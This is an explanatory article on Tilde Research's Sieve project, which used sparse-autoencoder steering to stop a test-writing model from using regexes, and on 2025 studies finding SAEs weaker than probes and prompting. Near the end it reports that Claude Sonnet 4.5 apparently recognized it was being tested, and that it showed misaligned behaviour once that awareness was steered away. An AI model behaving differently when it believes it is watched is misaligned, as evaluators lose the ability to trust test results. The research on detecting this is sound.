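# Sieve and the debate over whether sparse autoencoders are useful

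## What was Sieve, and what did it find?

Tilde Research's *Sieve* is a December 2024 case study in controlling a language model by editing its internal state. Adam Karvonen, Dhruv Pai, Mason Wang and Ben Keigwin described it in a blog post titled "Sieve: SAEs Beat Baselines on a Real-World Task". They tried to stop models that write software tests from using regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text, without making the models worse at anything else. They used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They reported that SAEs beat the alternatives they tested.

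Sieve's modest achievement, keeping regular expressions out of some test code, drew attention because of the state of interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the numbers inside a neural network represent. SAEs were among its most popular tools by late 2024, but researchers still judged them mostly by proxies: how far the rewritten activation is from the original (reconstruction error), how few dictionary entries the SAE needs, how much the language model's predictions worsen when the rewritten activation replaces the original, and how easily people can make sense of the entries. An SAE can do well on all of these and still not be useful. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* criticizes such indirect measures for leaving "a big gap in our understanding of the usefulness of SAEs".

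That work replaced the proxies with a task that researchers already understood well, indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has to finish a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* then compared several kinds of SAE on the same task. These are better tests than reconstruction error, but the task has no practical use.

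Sieve started from a problem that a company had already tried to fix by ordinary means before anyone tried an SAE. The problem was a downstream task, meaning one that people can describe and score without mentioning interpretability. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained a few months later why such tasks matter. Nobody has a correct list of the concepts a language model uses, so nobody can check an SAE's dictionary against one. If an SAE outperformed existing methods on a downstream task, that would be another kind of evidence that its dictionary captures something real about the model.

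This account is based on the project's code repository, the model card for the SAEs the team trained, a summary by the interpretability researcher Sam Marks in *Sam Marks's Shortform*, and the discussion beneath that summary.

### Benchify's problem

The company was Benchify, a startup that used a language model to write fuzz tests. A fuzz test calls a piece of code with many generated inputs and checks that some property holds every time. For example, if a function should convert any date to the form 2024-12-05, a fuzz test would call it with thousands of random dates and check the format of each output.

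A programmer could write that check with a regular expression (regex) or with string methods, a programming language's built-in text operations. The regex `^\d{4}-\d{2}-\d{2}$` matches four digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen and two digits. The string-method version splits the answer at the hyphens, then checks that there are three parts and that each has the right length and contains only digits. This version is longer but harder to get subtly wrong. A wrong check produces false positives, where the test fails although the code under test is fine, and a programmer looks for a bug that does not exist.

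Benchify had noticed that its model was much more likely to write a test free of false positives when it used string methods instead of regexes, even if the tests then covered somewhat less. The company accepted the lower coverage and wanted the model to stop using regexes.

According to Marks, Benchify had already tried better prompts and had asked a second model to rewrite the answers, but had discarded both approaches. Prompting seems to have been difficult because the task instructions were already long and complicated. Changing the prompt to fix the regexes made the model misbehave in other ways, which Marks compares to whack-a-mole. The Sieve team also repeated the ban on regexes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before it starts to write, and saw no improvement. Pai called this "very circumstantial evidence", which is fair because repetition is only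 one of many things a prompt writer could try.

Karvonen was an independent consultant from September 2024 to January 2025 and worked on the steering project during that time. The plan was to change what happens inside the model without changing the prompt.

### Activations, latents and directions

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model passes a list of a few thousand numbers from layer to layer, and each layer adds to these numbers. This list is the activation, x below. A single number in it rarely means much on its own. The working assumption behind SAEs is that concepts correspond to directions, so "a regex is coming" would be a particular mixture of many of the numbers.

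An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns the activation into a much longer list, a, in which nearly every entry is zero:

a = σ(E x + b)

The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

x̂ = D a + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the lists of constants b and c so that x̂ is close to x. The function σ turns negative values into zero. In the TopK variant, which the Sieve team used for one of its models, σ also sets all but the k largest entries to zero, so at most k entries can be active at once.

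Each position in a is a latent (many papers say "feature"). Row i of E determines how strongly latent i is active on a given token, and column i of D is the direction that the latent contributes to the rebuilt activation. An SAE can therefore be used both to detect a feature and to steer the model along its direction. A latent may come to track regexes if a regex direction helps to rebuild activations, even though the training doesn't target regexes. A person then has to find that latent, and the indices of the chosen latents are written into Sieve's code by hand.

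Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it generates text. It does not require an SAE, since the direction of the edit can come from labelled examples. For instance, a linear probe is a classifier that computes w · x + t from an activation x and outputs "yes" when the result is above zero. Training sets w and t using examples labelled "regex" or "no regex", and w can then serve as a steering direction. Probes take little compute and are well understood, so they are a natural baseline, meaning a simpler or established method that a new one must beat to show that it adds something.

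A probe can be misled by its training examples. If the regex examples also happen to be longer than the others, or deal with different subjects, the probe may learn to detect length or subject instead. An SAE avoids this problem because it is trained without labels, but it may not have a latent for the concept someone cares about.

### The interventions

Tilde Research lists four types of intervention in the repository: constant SAE steering, conditional SAE steering, contrastive steering vectors and probe-based steering. Each method changes x at a chosen layer, and the later layers use the changed version.

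Constant SAE steering is the simplest method. It subtracts s · d from the activation at every token, whatever the text is about, where d is the decoder direction of the regex latent and s is a chosen strength. A benchmarking tool described in *Easily Evaluate SAE-Steered Models with EleutherAI* handled only this kind of steering.

The drawback is that steering affects the model even where there is nothing to correct. Shortly before Sieve, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified latents involved in refusing harmful requests. The model became more robust against attempts to talk it into answering, but its general capabilities declined, and they described the tension between robustness and capability as fundamental. In late 2024, there was therefore reason to expect that steering a coding model would make its code worse.

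Conditional steering is meant to avoid this by using the detector half of the SAE to determine when to steer. In the per-token version, the code computes how active the regex latent is on the current token and shifts the activation along d only if the latent is active.

To illustrate the difference, suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that the regex latent's activation is the second number minus 1 (or zero, if that is negative). Its direction d is (0, 1) and the strength s is 4. Suppose also that x is (3, 5) on a token where the model is about to write a regex, and (3, 0.5) on a token where it is writing an ordinary loop.

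| Token | x | Latent's activation | After constant steering | After per-token conditional steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading towards a regex | (3, 5) | 5 − 1 = 4 | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Ordinary loop | (3, 0.5) | 0.5 − 1 < 0, so 0 | (3, −3.5) | (3, 0.5) |

Both methods treat the first token identically. On the second, constant steering moves the activation to −3.5, a value the model may never have processed before, and this change has nothing to do with the loop the model is writing. Conditional steering leaves the second token's activation unchanged, so the rest of the model runs as it would without steering.

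The real code works with thousands of numbers instead of two, and the size of the shift depends on the latent's activation as well as the chosen strength. The code needs to compute only the chosen latents, not the whole autoencoder, so it adds little work per token. The repository also has a per-input version of conditional steering, which switches steering on or off for a whole input at once. This is less precise, because the loop token in the example would also get the push if it were in the same input as the regex.

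The team computed the contrastive steering vectors with contrastive activation addition (CAA). This method averages the activations from examples with the behaviour and from examples without it, then subtracts one average from the other to get the steering direction. Probe-based steering gets its direction from a trained linear probe instead. Both methods need a set of examples, and according to Marks, the researchers curated the sets in Sieve themselves.

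Conditional steering with an SAE differs from constant steering with a contrastive vector in both the source of the direction and the presence of a switch, so if it performs better, the switch might account for the whole improvement. Probes and contrastive vectors can also work as switches, since each gives a score for how regex-like an activation is. The team did look at how well these methods classify. The repository includes a script that compares SAE encoder directions, contrastive vectors and linear probes purely as classifiers, and Marks's summary says that the comparison with probing covered classification as well as steering.

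### The evaluation

The team ran the comparison on two small open models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Meta's Llama family. For Gemma, they could use an existing SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection Google DeepMind had released that year. The repository's example loads an SAE for layer 8 with about 16,000 latents, about 71 of which are active on an average token.

Karvonen, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained their own SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, as described in *sieve_coding*. These were TopK SAEs for layers 8, 10 and 12, with k at 64 or 512, trained on 1 billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions. Training took around nine hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Evaluating a single steering method on one processor took about as long, so training time was not much of an obstacle here. However, the SAEs were narrow in scope, and the model card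 advises against using them for general purposes. Training them required no labels, but someone still had to choose to train them on Python.

The evaluation generated 200 pieces of test code with each method and counted how many contained regexes. That sample is big enough to detect large differences between methods, but not small ones. A measured rate of 10%, for example, has a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points either way. A drop from half of all outputs to almost none would be clear, but a difference between 3% and 1% would be only six outputs against two, which could be chance.

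To check whether steering had damaged the model more generally, the team also ran MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a standard multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects from law to chemistry. If it had, the model's score should fall. Counting regexes can't detect this damage on its own, because a model that produces gibberish also produces no regexes.

MMLU is a reasonable check on constant steering, which affects every token of every question, but it is a lenient one for conditional steering. Law questions, for example, contain no regexes, so a latent that is specific to regexes will stay inactive through nearly all of MMLU, and the score can hardly change. A good score then confirms that steering stays off when it should, but it is little evidence of the quality of the code the model writes when steering is on, which was what Benchify cared about. The repository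 has a separate tool that uses a language model to grade the quality of the generated output.

Every method also has a strength setting. Turning it up removes more regexes but tends to do more harm, so a comparison at only one strength could make either method look better than it is. The team tested each method at a range of strengths and plotted the results as a curve. One method Pareto-dominates another if, for every setting of the second, some setting of the first does at least as well on both counts and better on at least one. The first method is then the better choice however a user weighs regexes against side effects.

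Tilde Research claims "Pareto dominance of SAE-based methods on fine-grained control" and shows the curves for the different models. Karvonen describes the result as "convincingly beating baseline methods".

Pareto dominance is a strong claim about ranking, but it doesn't measure the size of the gap, and it holds only against the methods compared. Those methods were sensible, and together with Benchify's own failed attempts they covered more alternatives than a typical SAE demonstration of the time. They did not include simply discarding any output that contained a regex and generating another. Benchify also never put the steered model into production.

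## How did interpretability researchers respond to Sieve?

Much of the public discussion of Sieve took place under a short post by Sam Marks on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where AI safety researchers discuss new work. Marks wrote in *All of Sam Marks's Comments + Replies* that, if the result was true, it was the first known use of SAEs on a "found-in-the-wild" problem and "a big milestone for the field of interpretability". He also praised Karvonen for spotting the problem and correctly predicting that interpretability could solve it.

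The people who replied mostly accepted that the steering had worked. They asked why it had worked and whether Benchify had needed steering at all, since an ordinary program can find a regex in finished code and have the model try again.

### Marks's explanation

Marks said the result occurred because good labelled data for a regex probe were hard to get and because steering with SAE latents had fewer side effects than the alternatives.

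The point about data fit a view Marks already held, that interpretability will be useful where something structural stops people from collecting the right examples. He later gave the example of a model that might tell people either what it believes is correct or what it expects them to believe is correct. The two behaviors produce the same answer whenever the person is right. A probe would need examples where the person is wrong to tell them apart, and people who label data can't mark the cases they are wrong about.

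Regexes don't present this obstacle, because a programmer can write the same check twice, once with a regex and once with string methods, to get a matched pair of examples. Marks called the data "tricky and annoying" to make rather than "structurally difficult", and weakly guessed that someone very good at generating synthetic data could train probes that beat the SAEs. He gave about a 30% chance that the Sieve researchers had just been unlucky with their data.

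He did not consider this a serious objection to SAEs, because a tool that saves people such work is still useful. The saving is plausible, since Tilde Research notes that its probe methods took longer to run than the others because they required generating data and training the probes first. But using an SAE also takes work. Somebody has to find the regex latent, normally by looking at which latents are active on examples of regexes. Those examples can be fewer and messier than the ones a probe would need, since they only have to identify a latent that already exists. On this account, the SAE's advantage is convenience, and it shrinks as good synthetic data become easier to make.

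Goodfire, an interpretability company, later made a related argument when it wrote about SAE probes that detect personal information for the Japanese company Rakuten. It argued that most evaluations might underestimate how useful SAEs are in practice, because they had used well-defined classification tasks with high-quality labels and test data close to the training data. Sieve's task was just as well defined, but it had no ready-made labels.

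The lack of side effects surprised Marks more. He would have expected prompts to specify a behaviour more precisely than changes to the activations could, because prompts are written in natural language. He guessed that larger models would follow instructions like Benchify's without help, in which case Sieve would be fixing a temporary weakness. He wondered whether similar problems, perhaps jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules), might persist at any scale, but said he had a hard time drawing a general lesson.

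### Why the side effects were small

One commenter found this less puzzling because the steering is conditional. It does nothing when the latent is inactive, whereas a prompt is present on every input. That would also explain Benchify's trouble with changing its prompt.

The commenter added that the results depend heavily on how well the latent works as a classifier. If it stays inactive when the model begins a regex, the steering doesn't act and the model writes the regex. If it is active on other code, the steering changes code it should have left alone. In a 400-token test with no regex, a latent that is wrongly active on 1% of tokens would disturb about four of them. At 20%, it would disturb about 80, and conditional steering would start to resemble constant steering. A latent that tracked pattern matching in general would be especially bad for Benchify, because it would also be active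 on the string methods the company wanted.

A probe can also serve as the switch, so if better examples would make the probe more accurate, they would also reduce the side effects of steering. Marks's two explanations may therefore be largely the same, since the side effects would depend on the data too.

Another commenter asked whether there was anything special about Sieve here, since clamping a latent to zero is always conditional in this sense. Clamping subtracts whatever the latent currently contributes, and if it contributes nothing, nothing changes. The discussion also brought in orthogonalisation, which removes the activation's whole component along a direction d. If d has length 1, the new activation is

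x − (x · d) d

In the earlier two-number example, where d is (0, 1), orthogonalisation turns both the regex token (3, 5) and the loop token (3, 0.5) into (3, 0). The loop token moves by 0.5, compared with 4 under constant steering and 0 under conditional steering. A commenter in the thread wrote that removing a direction should do little damage where the direction is hardly present, while constant steering probably always has side effects.

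Orthogonalisation needs only a direction, so it works without an SAE. It would have been a useful comparison for Sieve, but Tilde Research's list of methods does not include it.

### Could Benchify have just tried again?

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris raised the main objection in a reply to Marks. He suggested that it would be easy to detect regexes in the output and use rejection sampling, which means generating an output, checking it, and generating again if it breaks a rule. Python programs normally use regexes through a module called `re`, so a simple text search finds nearly all of them. Rejection sampling doesn't modify the model, so it can't damage it, and a reliable check lets no regexes through. Shlegeris granted that the best speed would require some custom code, but SAEs require that as well.

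Marks guessed that Benchify would have to regenerate entire blocks of code instead of single lines. He also wondered whether regexes were too common for the method to work, and urged the team to test it unless there was a practical reason not to.

In *All of Adam Karvonen's Comments + Replies*, Karvonen called rejection sampling "a strong baseline that we hadn't considered" and suspected that it would perform well. He agreed with Marks about blocks. By the time a model writes the line with the regex, its earlier code is often already written for that approach. That code may lack an import or variable that another solution would need, and retrying only the regex line would leave it unchanged.

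If each attempt breaks the rule with probability p, independently of the others, a model needs an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts to produce an accepted output. A model that uses a regex 10% of the time needs about 1.11 attempts per test, and steering that cut the rate to 1% would reduce this to about 1.01. Saving a tenth of an attempt per test is hardly worth training an SAE for.

The commenter who gave these figures was arguing for steering when there are many rules. With twenty independent rules, each broken 10% of the time, an attempt has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of satisfying them all, and the average number of attempts needed rises to 8.2. If steering cut every failure rate to 1%, the chance would be about 82% (0.99²⁰) and the average would be 1.2 attempts.

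The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if steering can suppress twenty behaviours at once without the edits interfering with each other. Marks pointed out that using SAEs to fix many behaviours intervenes more heavily on the model and might have further downsides. Benchify's prompt already worked well enough for every constraint except the one on regexes, so it did not have many behaviours to fix.

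Throwing away the whole output after every failure is also wasteful. The same commenter suggested that a system that caught violations early and backtracked might need even less computation, though it would be much more complex. For example, if each of the twenty rules applied to its own block and the system could regenerate only the faulty block, the average computation would fall from 8.2 times that of a single attempt to 1.11 times.

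With one rule, the average number of attempts depends on how often the model uses regexes. It needs two attempts if it uses them 50% of the time and ten if it uses them 90% of the time, so Marks's worry about the rate was fair. Even at a high rate, Benchify could combine the two methods by steering the model to use regexes rarely and rejecting any outputs that still contained them.

Karvonen also replied that the team was now looking for tasks where string matching cannot measure success, because steering is most likely to be practical there. That is sensible, but Sieve is weak evidence about what the team would find. A few months later, Marks faced a similar question about his own method, SHIFT, which removes an unwanted cue from a classifier by switching off the SAE latents that carry it. SHIFT had stopped a classifier of people's biographies from relying on gender, but another researcher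 then got similar performance by deleting gendered words from the text.

Marks thought it was shaky to defend SHIFT by saying that it would still work on subtler cues, where deleting words would fail. SHIFT may have worked only because it amounted to deleting words, in which case it might fail on the same cues, and only more experiments could settle the question. The same doubt applies to regexes. Their conspicuous notation and the module name that usually accompanies them make them easy to find with a text search, and may also be why an SAE had a clean latent for them. Both methods could fail on a subtler coding habit.

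### Rewinding instead of starting over

Arthur Conmy, one of the researchers behind Gemma Scope, had already suggested a less wasteful method to Dhruv Pai on 1 December. Every 100 tokens or so, a program would check whether the model had just used a regex. If it had, the program would rewind about 100 tokens, insert a comment such as "Don't use regex here", and let the model continue. This would discard a short stretch of text instead of a whole test.

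Pai replied the next day that this seemed a reasonable baseline, but that resampling would take a lot of compute and inserting a useful comment would be difficult. He added that the team had tried repeating the ban in the system prompt without success, and he saw no principled reason why that should work much worse than Conmy's comment.

Rewinding probably takes less computation than Pai feared. Another commenter pointed to KV caching, which stores intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed. After a rewind, the model has to process only the new text.

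The comparison with the system prompt isn't decisive either. A reminder in the system prompt may come hundreds of tokens before the regex, while Conmy's comment would appear close to where the model went wrong. Even if the comment had no effect, the rewind would give the model another chance to choose string methods. Karvonen's point about commitment is a better objection, since rewinding 100 tokens may not reach back to before the model committed to a regex. Rewinding to the start of the function would usually solve that.

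### Speed and deployment

Shlegeris also expected that SAE steering would require tricky changes to the speed-critical code that runs the model. Marks answered that the team seemed only to have added a hook, a small function that runs when activations pass a given layer. Shlegeris replied that the hook relied on Transformers, a popular library for running language models that is much slower than dedicated serving software such as vLLM and probably too slow for production. The steering adds little computation, but it is hard to add to fast serving software that was not built for it.

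One commenter proposed getting around this by adding a nearly empty layer to the model. Its attention part would do nothing, and a few of its neurons would detect the latent and write the correction. Serving software could then run the result as an ordinary Llama model with one extra layer. The time for each pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, so adding one to Llama 3.1 8B's 32 would make each pass about 3% longer. By that estimate, steering would take less time than regenerating whole outputs once more than about 3% of them contained a regex. However, the neurons would approximate the SAE's calculation rather than reproduce it exactly, and the commenter offered this only as an idea.

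Karvonen explained that the team had used Transformers for simplicity and that Benchify had not deployed the method because it was prioritizing parts of its product unrelated to machine learning. Marks had wanted to see whether Benchify would use the steering or discover a flaw nobody had noticed, and a change of priorities isn't evidence of either. In later comments, Karvonen did not report a deployment or a test of rejection sampling.

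## What did the negative results of 2025 find, and why did Google DeepMind cut back?

Sieve tested SAEs on a single behaviour. Between January and March 2025, three studies compared them with simpler methods on hundreds of concepts and more than a hundred classification tasks, and the simpler methods did better in most of the comparisons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had created Gemma Scope, published the last of the three studies and announced at the same time that it would do less research on SAEs.

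### AUROC and out-of-distribution tests

All three studies scored classifiers by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Suppose a regex probe scores three pieces of code with regexes at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two pieces without them at 0.5 and 0.1. The positive example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a positive and a negative, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Only the order of the scores matters, so researchers can compare classifiers without first choosing a cutoff for a "yes".

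A classifier with a high AUROC on familiar data may still do badly on unfamiliar data. Researchers check for this with out-of-distribution (OOD) tests, which use data that differ in kind from the training data. For instance, people will try to get past a filter for harmful requests with tricks that nobody had invented when developers trained the filter.

It was plausible that SAEs would do well on such data. A dense probe, which reads the whole activation, can learn coincidental patterns in its training examples. A probe limited to a few latents, each standing for a recognizable concept, should have fewer such patterns to learn.

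### Steering towards 500 concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared about a dozen ways of steering a model or detecting a concept in text. They took 500 concepts from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents and used language models to generate 144 training examples for each, half with the concept and half without. The detection test also included hard negatives, which use a related word in the wrong sense. For a concept about river banks, a hard negative might be a passage about banks that lend money.

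The steering test measured how well each method could make Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B include a given concept in their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero. This means a model can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the instruction. For each method and concept, Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength that scored best on half of the instructions, then tested it on the other half.

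| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | 0.741 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning (all weights) | 0.676 | not tested |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen using training data | 0.157 | 0.917 |
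| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples. LoReFT and LoRA use less compute because they train only a small number of added parameters. The score for fine-tuning all the weights covers only the smaller model and 20 concepts. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detection and steering. Difference in means is the calculation behind Sieve's contrastive vectors.

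Much of the SAEs' deficit in detection came from the labels. An automatic system had written each latent's label from text that activated it, and Wu and colleagues note that such labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract concepts. When they ignored the labels and picked the latent that best separated the training examples, AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is close to the best methods, but a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914, so a high score did not require much insight into the model.

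Choosing a better detector did not improve steering, and the score fell slightly. Difference in means beat the SAEs in 58.7% of steering comparisons, counting ties as half, and the SAEs beat linear probes. All three methods scored far below prompting, and the gap was wider on the larger model. Prompting averaged about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma and 1.07 on the 9-billion-parameter one, while the SAEs averaged about 0.17 on both.

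This test used constant rather than conditional SAE steering. A 2026 reply, *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines*, disputes the ranking, according to *Methodological disaster zone* (2026).

### Adding SAE probes to a toolkit

In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which SAEs ought to help with classification. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran most of the experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

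To build an SAE probe, they ran each example through the model and computed the SAE's latents on the last token. They kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, then trained a linear classifier on those. The baselines applied five methods to the raw activation: logistic regression (a standard linear probe), regression on a compressed version of the activation, nearest neighbours, decision trees and a small neural network.

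Anyone who tries many SAE probes on 113 datasets and reports the best test scores will find some that beat the baselines by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who can't see the test data. In their "quiver of arrows" test, they trained every available method on each dataset, chose the one with the highest AUROC on a separate validation set, and then measured its test score. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the available methods.

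Giving the practitioner another method to choose from can lower the test score. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.93 on the validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.94, so the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If logistic regression then scores 0.92 on the test data and the SAE probe scores 0.90, the extra option has lowered the test score by 0.02. Something similar happened under standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples. The practitioner chose SAE probes on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

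Good data leave little for an SAE to add, so the harder conditions were a fairer test. The researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples in one series of experiments and varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in another. Access to SAE probes produced no meaningful average improvement at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. Because this corrupted the validation labels too, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and again the SAE did not help.

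They tested OOD performance on eight datasets with altered test examples, such as translated text or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally transferred better. In one task, an SAE latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it did not activate on the French phrase at all. A person reading the latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", would not have expected this failure. The researchers also had a language model remove latents that looked irrelevant to the task. This raised OOD AUROC by 0.024 on the living-room task and 0.052 on another, much less than the probes had lost on the altered data.

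### When the baseline was too weak

These results conflicted with earlier work by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. Their probes used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, instead of its activation on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

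That looks like a real advantage for SAEs, but the baseline in this comparison still saw only the last token. Bricken and colleagues had given their baseline the whole text by taking the highest value of each number in the activation. Single numbers in an activation mean little, so this works poorly. A better baseline learns which tokens to pay attention to. For activations x₁ to xₙ, it computes

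score = Σₜ wₜ (xₜ · v), with w = softmax(x₁ · q, …, xₙ · q)

where softmax turns the n values into positive weights that add up to 1. Training sets both q, which determines how much each token counts, and v, which reads the concept from it. Once this probe was among the baselines, the SAEs' win rate fell to 8.7%.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe promising SAE results that disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline. This also happened when they used SAEs to find flaws in datasets. One latent, active on ungrammatical sentences, repeatedly conflicted with the labels in CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of the labels turned out to be doubtful. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. But ordinary logistic regression also identified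 the mislabelled sentences.

The SAE still had some advantage on the examples that the vote judged to be mislabelled, where the single latent was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the faulty labels. This makes sense, since the latent's training had not used those labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether newer SAE designs did better on these tasks, comparing eight published between October 2023 and December 2024. Later designs scored slightly higher in standard conditions, but the trend was not statistically significant.

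### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's team tested the OOD argument on a task with an obvious use, recognizing when a user wants help with something harmful. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the results in March 2025 as "Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research". Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had also worked on the study of 113 datasets, so the two studies are not fully independent.

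The training data included harmful requests and ordinary instructions, and the team made both kinds harder to recognize. They put some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, and they wrote harmless tasks that used harmful-looking text, such as counting its words. A request kept its "harmful" label whether or not the jailbreak worked on the model. The OOD set used different sources, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capitals. The training set had 4,046 examples, the validation set had 1,014 and the OOD set had 3,850.

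A dense linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and about 0.999 on the OOD set. The best single SAE latent did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes on somewhere between five and twenty latents could fit it and also did well on new examples of the same kind. But their performance dropped more on the OOD set than the dense probe's did, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

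The SAEs might have been at a disadvantage because their training data had not included the model's own chat responses, so the team fine-tuned them on chats. This closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs on chat data alone worked about as well as fine-tuning, so a better training mix did not look like an easy way to close the rest of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, x̂, instead of on the original x. These probes could use everything the SAE had kept, so they were not limited by a shortage of latents. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, they lost only 0.0018 of AUROC on in-distribution test data but 0.048 on the OOD set, so the SAE had discarded some of the information that carries over to new data.

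That can't be the whole explanation. The team offers several others and suspects a mixture. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no short list of latents for it. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some. It may also have latents for misleading patterns that are just as clean as its latents for the real ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not stop it from using the misleading ones.

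The linear probe's near-perfect score also left almost no room for an SAE to do better. But the team had said it would be encouraged if an SAE came close while working differently from the baseline, so the result still counts against SAEs. It is also good news for linear probes, which Smith and colleagues think developers could already use as monitors that need little compute.

SAEs helped the team find a flaw in its data before the main experiment began. In an early version of the data, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team fixed this and other formatting differences, and doubted that it would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, short of reading through the data. The fix also helped the linear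 probe, so the final comparison somewhat understates the SAE's contribution. However, Kantamneni and colleagues had found a similar punctuation problem in one of their datasets and showed that running a linear probe over millions of tokens of other text would have exposed it too.

### The decision to cut back

The team called its probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". It also cited the two studies above and work by Farrell, Lau and Conmy, in which suppressing SAE latents worked less well than existing methods for making a model forget knowledge relevant to bioweapons. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had also found that linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

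Known defects in SAEs added to the doubts. Weak activations of a latent often have no clear meaning. A latent for a general concept can also fail to activate on cases that a more specific latent has taken over, which is called feature absorption. Clear successes against good baselines were rare and mostly in narrow settings, and the team counted Sieve among these. The team argued that if SAEs were a great advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat other methods.

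The argument for cutting back is about how researchers should spend their time. Much of the field had worked on SAEs in the hope that they would make models broadly understandable, and a tool that is only sometimes useful does not justify as much work. The evidence supports that conclusion better than it supports a general verdict on SAEs. All three studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 models, so a weakness specific to those SAEs could have affected all three results, although the replication on Llama makes that explanation less likely.

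The team stopped fundamental research on understanding and improving SAEs "for the moment". It kept using SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour, and still saw value in others studying why they fail on practical tasks. It thought researchers should spend much less effort on improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. It planned to turn to model diffing (finding out how two models differ), models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before they answer.

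### What the team did next

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained its new approach in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thought it had made "significant tactical errors" by measuring progress through reconstruction and sparsity instead of practical tasks. It concluded that SAEs are powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but that someone who already knows what to look for will usually do better by building a dataset. The team noted a partial exception in classifiers for personal information, where SAEs seemed to do better overall but worse on English-only data.

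Its main example came from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour, apparently because it often recognized that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The best vector came from a single contrasting pair of prompts, and SAEs did not beat it. The Google DeepMind team now recommends starting with simple methods such as prompting, probes and steering vectors, and trying complicated ones only when those fail.

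The same month, the team released its largest set of SAEs so far. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Transcoders are related networks that imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. The announcement repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority and presents the release as a tool for other researchers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) attribute the release to a surge of outside research with SAEs. They made the SAEs for the chat models by fine-tuning existing SAEs on the models' own responses, as the team had recommended in March, and used a training method that reduces feature absorption.

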